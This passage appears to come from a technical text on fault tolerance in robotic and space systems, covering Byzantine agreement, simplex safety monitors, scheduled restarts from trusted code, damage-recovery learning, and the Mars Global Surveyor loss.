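Adding a fourth unit, a safety computer, solves the problem. It also receives the decision, all three recipients send one another the value they received, and each follows the majority. If the right controller is faulty, the left one still has "go" from both the navigation computer and the safety computer. If the navigation computer is faulty, the three recipients are healthy, so they all end up with the same three values and reach the same majority.

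Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) that a system needs at least 3m + 1 units to tolerate m faulty ones, so more than two-thirds of the units must be healthy. Tolerating one fault takes four units, two faults take seven and three take ten. This requirement is stricter than the 2t + 1 units needed for t faults in the PMC model, which assumes that all the test results reach one place unaltered.

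Lamport and colleagues also found that agreement is possible with any number of faulty units if no unit can forge another's messages. With digital signatures, the right controller could not forge a "stop" order, and if the navigation computer sent conflicting orders, its signatures on them would reveal the fault. Signatures need computing time and protected keys. They also guarantee only agreement, so the healthy units may all carry out the same bad decision from a faulty navigation computer.

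### Nyagudi's layered vote

The monograph that claims platforms usually cannot detect intrinsic threats also proposes a way to survive some of them. Nyagudi calls it a "molecular" topology, in which many chips in different parts of the weapon perform the same functions. Each reading passes through three layers:

1. Integrity modules discard absurd or erroneous data.
2. Confidence modules compare the remaining data from many chips and score each value by how often it occurs.
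3. Integrators pass on only values with a high enough score. The threshold depends on the operation, so 50% may be enough for one task and 95% too little for another.

Spreading the chips around the vehicle would help against local damage, and Nyagudi wants the autopilot modules to have different designs, which should reduce common-mode faults. But the score measures only agreement, so a wrong position could score 100% if every chip used the same jammed or spoofed satellite signal. The integrity modules could also discard a surprising but correct reading, as Hakuto-R's filter did at the crater rim.

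Nyagudi describes the design as "purely at conceptualization and basic functions level" and expects the software to be the hardest part. The proposal includes no tests, failure rates or estimates of the extra weight and power, so it provides no evidence of how well the design would work.

### A simple controller in reserve

Voting needs several units that can do the whole job. The simplex architecture needs only one, plus a much simpler backup. Crenshaw (2008) traces it to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha, whose title, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, describes the idea. A simplex system has three parts:

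- a high-performance controller, which does the job but which nobody can fully verify
- a safe controller, which does less but is simple enough to verify
- a monitor, which switches to the safe controller before the system reaches a state from which that controller could not recover

On the delivery robot, the high-performance controller might be a neural network that plans the route, and the safe controller might only apply the brakes. At 1.5 metres a second, the monitor can calculate the switching distance as follows, for a stationary obstacle:

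- distance between checks, at ten a second: 0.15 metres
- distance before the brakes respond, after 0.2 seconds: 0.30 metres
- braking distance at 1 metre per second squared: 1.5² ÷ 2 ≈ 1.13 metres

The total is about 1.6 metres. If the robot comes this close to an obstacle without slowing down, the monitor applies the brakes. Because the monitor detects the approaching danger rather than the fault, it brakes whether the network misread the image, contained a backdoor or received a bad instruction.

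The monitor still needs accurate values for distance, speed and braking deceleration. If the lidar reads half a metre too far, the robot will hit the obstacle at about 1 metre a second. If worn brakes provide only 0.7 metres per second squared, it will hit at about 0.8 metres a second. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that physical failures can change how a system responds, so a safe controller designed for the healthy system may no longer work. Their version of the architecture aims to handle both physical and software failures.

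The two controllers must also not fail together. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Nesti, Salamini and colleagues ran both on one chip but separated them with a hypervisor, a small program that divides a computer into isolated parts. The learned controller, a neural network, ran under Linux in one part. The monitor, the safe controller and the connections to the sensors and motors were in the other, so an attacker who took over Linux could not directly command the motors. The researchers tested this on a small rover and a balancing pendulum, and report that the safe controller prevented failures caused by the learned one. A defect in the shared chip could still affect both parts. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) warns that a safety case must examine everything the two sides share, including sensors,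 power, memory and timing.

If the monitor returns control too soon, the robot may alternate rapidly between controllers and become unstable. Nesti and colleagues suggest remedies such as requiring a wider margin before switching back. A monitor set conservatively also makes the robot stop unnecessarily.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, try to reduce these unnecessary stops in self-driving cars. They build on an earlier design whose safety layer finds obstacles by their shape in lidar data, without a neural network. It is certain to detect any obstacle that meets this condition:

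height ≥ k × distance + b

The constants k and b depend on the lidar and the software. If k is 0.02 and b is 5 centimetres, the layer will detect obstacles at least 15 centimetres tall from 5 metres away, but only those at least 45 centimetres tall from 20 metres away. The car must therefore drive slowly enough to stop within the distance at which the layer can detect the smallest dangerous obstacle.

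The older design braked for any obstacle in view that the network had missed. Bansal and colleagues let the safety layer use the network's estimate of the lane markings, so that the car brakes only for obstacles in its own lane and eases off the accelerator for those in the next one. They prove that this is safe when only obstacle detection fails, as long as the lane estimate is correct and does not depend on obstacle detection. If both fail, using the lane estimate increases the danger. For example, if each fault has a 50% chance of affecting whatever depends on it, the probability of unsafe behaviour is 50% with the older safety layer, 62.5% with the new one and 75% with none.

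The proof also assumes that all the sensors and brakes work and that obstacles do not move, though it still holds for obstacles moving away. In the test system, a single network produced both the lane estimate and the obstacle detections from the same camera and lidar data. Bansal and colleagues consider the two outputs independent, but a fault in the shared part of the network could plausibly affect both.

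Newer proposals extend the architecture to controllers built on large general-purpose AI models. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the safe controller does not have to match the advanced controller's abilities. This keeps the safe controller simple, but the robot may abandon its task whenever that controller takes over.

### Restarting from trusted code

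Restarting a computer clears its working memory, which removes many latent errors and any hostile code that exists only there. A robot can do this on a schedule, without waiting for evidence of a problem. *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (2022) describes the cycle:

1. A timer restarts the computer, whether or not anything is wrong.
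2. The computer loads a trusted copy of its software from read-only memory.
3. For a short time, it disables all outside connections and runs only a safe controller.
4. It sets an external hardware timer for the next restart, then returns to normal operation.

The timer must be outside the computer so that hostile code cannot cancel it. A watchdog that restarts the computer only after a crash would not stop an attacker who keeps the program running.

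The robot is vulnerable between restarts, but because of its inertia, even an attacker in complete control needs time to bring it from a safe state to an unsafe one. *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2017) relies on this delay. Each restart must begin early enough for the system to finish restarting and for the safe controller to recover before the robot reaches an unsafe state.

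Suppose the delivery robot's motors can drive it at no more than 2 metres a second, a restart takes half a second and the brakes need 2 metres to stop it. *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (2018) assumes that the motors keep following their last command during a restart, so in the worst case the robot continues at full speed. The condition is then:

2 × running time + 2 × 0.5 + 2 ≤ distance to the nearest hazard

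With 10 metres of clear space, the robot can run for 3.5 seconds before it must restart. If a restart took 2 seconds, the robot could run for only 2 seconds between restarts and would spend half its time restarting. With a road 1 metre away, no restart schedule is safe, because the robot could travel 3 metres while restarting and braking.

The method suits slower systems better. If a heating system is 20 degrees below its safety limit and can warm by at most 2 degrees a minute, it could run for about nine minutes before a half-minute restart. In either case, the main drawback is lost working time.

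Restarts do not repair a worn bearing or a defective processor, and an attacker may get back in as soon as the outside connections return. Reloading the original firmware at each restart would remove a hacked update, but if a corrupt supplier had altered that firmware, each restart would reinstall the malicious code.

### Adapting without a diagnosis

A robot with a broken leg may need a new way to walk more than it needs the name of the broken part. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, developed a method for finding one, which works as follows:

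1. Before the robot goes into service, a simulation of the undamaged robot builds a map of about 13,000 gaits with a predicted speed for each. The gaits differ in how much of the time each leg touches the ground.
2. After the damage, the robot tries the gait with the highest predicted speed and measures how fast it really moves.
3. If the result is poor, the software lowers its prediction for that gait and for similar ones, then tries the best remaining gait.
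4. The search stops when a gait performs nearly as well as the best prediction left on the map.

When a gait that relies heavily on the broken leg performs badly, the search also rates many similar gaits lower. A six-legged robot recovered from five kinds of damage, including broken and missing legs, in less than two minutes, typically within about a dozen trials. The researchers also tested a robotic arm with 14 kinds of joint damage. The search does not need a list of faults, but it can succeed only if the map contains a gait that suits the damage.

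In the original experiment, people had to return the robot to its starting position between trials. *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret, 2018) removed this step by having the robot learn while travelling towards its targets. A damaged six-legged robot recovered most of its ability to move without human help, in an area with obstacles. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) uses two neural networks to control a four-legged robot. One estimates from the robot's recent movements how its body and the ground are responding, and the other adjusts the walk within a fraction of a second.

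Many robots still depend on responses that their designers wrote in advance. One common way to organise a robot's actions and conditions is as branches of a behaviour tree, and in a standard tree designers usually have to include the recovery branches beforehand. Researchers have extended these trees with planning and learning, but *Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems* (Rostamnia, Filippone and colleagues, 2026), a review of 31 behaviour-tree studies, found that no single approach covers every need.

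Trial-and-error adaptation can help a robot survive physical damage if the robot still has another way to do its job. A six-legged robot has many other ways to walk, while a delivery robot with one jammed wheel may have no other way to move. The method also needs a correct measure of success. If the speed sensor reads too high for one gait, the robot may settle on that gait even though it is slow. Failed trials take time and can be dangerous, for example beside a road. The method does not protect against hostile code, which could falsify the measurements or ignore the result.

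### Recovery in the field

These experiments involve faults that the researchers chose. The dive reports of the underwater robot Sentry give some idea of how often missions survive whatever happens at sea. Thierauf and Scheutz divided the 445 dives as follows:

| Outcome | Dives | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded problem | 253 | 56.9% |
| Departure from the plan, but mission completed | 168 | 37.8% |
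| Mission aborted | 24 | 5.4% |

Of the 192 dives that departed from the plan, 168 (87.5%) still completed the mission. In some cases a software process crashed and restarted automatically. The faults that ended a mission were generally persistent ones, such as a failed motor or the complete loss of a sensor.

Thierauf and Scheutz do not separate recovery by the robot from intervention by its operators, and the departures include changes of plan because of weather or lack of time, so the 87.5% is not a rate of self-recovery. The reports do show that a robot can have frequent problems and still complete about 95% of its missions, at least with support from an experienced team.

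### When stopping is not safe

A system that can enter a safe state needs less redundancy, because it can do so whenever two units disagree. Sentry's operators can abort a dive, and the delivery robot can usually stop. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two different programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. The flap controls of the Airbus A310 also compared two programs and disconnected if the difference lasted too long, which was acceptable because the crew had procedures for landing safely without those controls.

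However, an aircraft in flight or a lander in descent cannot simply stop. If its two flight computers disagree and neither has a backup, disconnecting both leaves nothing to control the vehicle. These systems need enough redundant units to keep working after a fault, or a simpler controller that can still fly or land the vehicle. Both options add weight, and the backup helps only if it takes over early enough.

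The balancing pendulum that Nesti and colleagues used has the same difficulty on a small scale, because the pole falls if the controller switches off. The safe controller can restore the pole's balance only from a limited range of positions and speeds, so Nesti and colleagues calculated a region guaranteed to lie inside that range and used it to decide when to switch. This calculation is much harder for a complicated vehicle. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the quality of the estimated region as the main constraint on safe switching. The backup takes over too late if the region is too large and interrupts normal operation unnecessarily if it is too small.

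Even when a system has a designated safe state, that state may be unsafe in some situations. A delivery robot whose safety rule is to stop may do so halfway across a tram line, where a tram could hit it.

### Mars Global Surveyor: a harmful response to a false fault

Mars Global Surveyor had orbited Mars for most of its ten years in space when NASA lost contact with it in November 2006. It had redundant controls and an automatic contingency mode for emergencies. NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), the preliminary report of an internal review board, gives this account:

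1. In September 2005, operators updated the direction of the main antenna for contingency mode. They entered it in the two redundant control systems at different times and with slightly different precision. The difference was harmless.
2. In June 2006, operators tried to make the two values match but wrote the correction to the wrong memory addresses. This disabled the limits on the solar panels' movement and corrupted the antenna direction for contingency mode.
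3. On 2 November, a routine command drove one solar panel against its mechanical stop. The fault-protection software wrongly diagnosed a stuck panel and put the spacecraft into contingency mode.
4. In this mode, the spacecraft turned to a position that exposed one battery to direct sunlight, and the battery overheated.
5. The power software treated the high temperature as a sign of overcharging and stopped charging that battery too early on every orbit.
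6. The other battery could not support the spacecraft alone. Both probably ran out within 12 hours.

Meanwhile, the corrupted antenna direction kept the spacecraft from sending its measurements to Earth. During the last contact, operators had received alarms about a stuck panel, but other data showed that the panel moved freely on the backup controller, and nothing indicated immediate danger. At the next scheduled contact, about two hours later, the main receivers detected no normal signal. NASA JPL's *Report Reveals Likely Causes of Mars Spacecraft Loss* estimates that the spacecraft lost control of its orientation within 11 hours of its last communication.

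The board calls this only the likely cause because nobody recovered the spacecraft or its final data. But the account fits the command records and explains both the loss of power and the silence. The software responded automatically to a stuck panel and an overcharged battery, though neither fault existed. If it had not responded to the supposedly stuck panel, the spacecraft would probably have avoided the position that overheated its battery.

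Redundancy also contributed to the loss, because the fatal upload was meant to keep two copies of a setting identical. The wrong antenna direction then had no effect for almost five months. The board found that the operators had followed their procedures, but that the procedures were inadequate to catch the errors. It also found that the team should have reviewed the spacecraft's settings periodically. A full memory readout had already revealed the harmless difference in precision. A second readout after the June upload, checked against the intended values, could have revealed both harmful errors while the spacecraft could still receive a correction.
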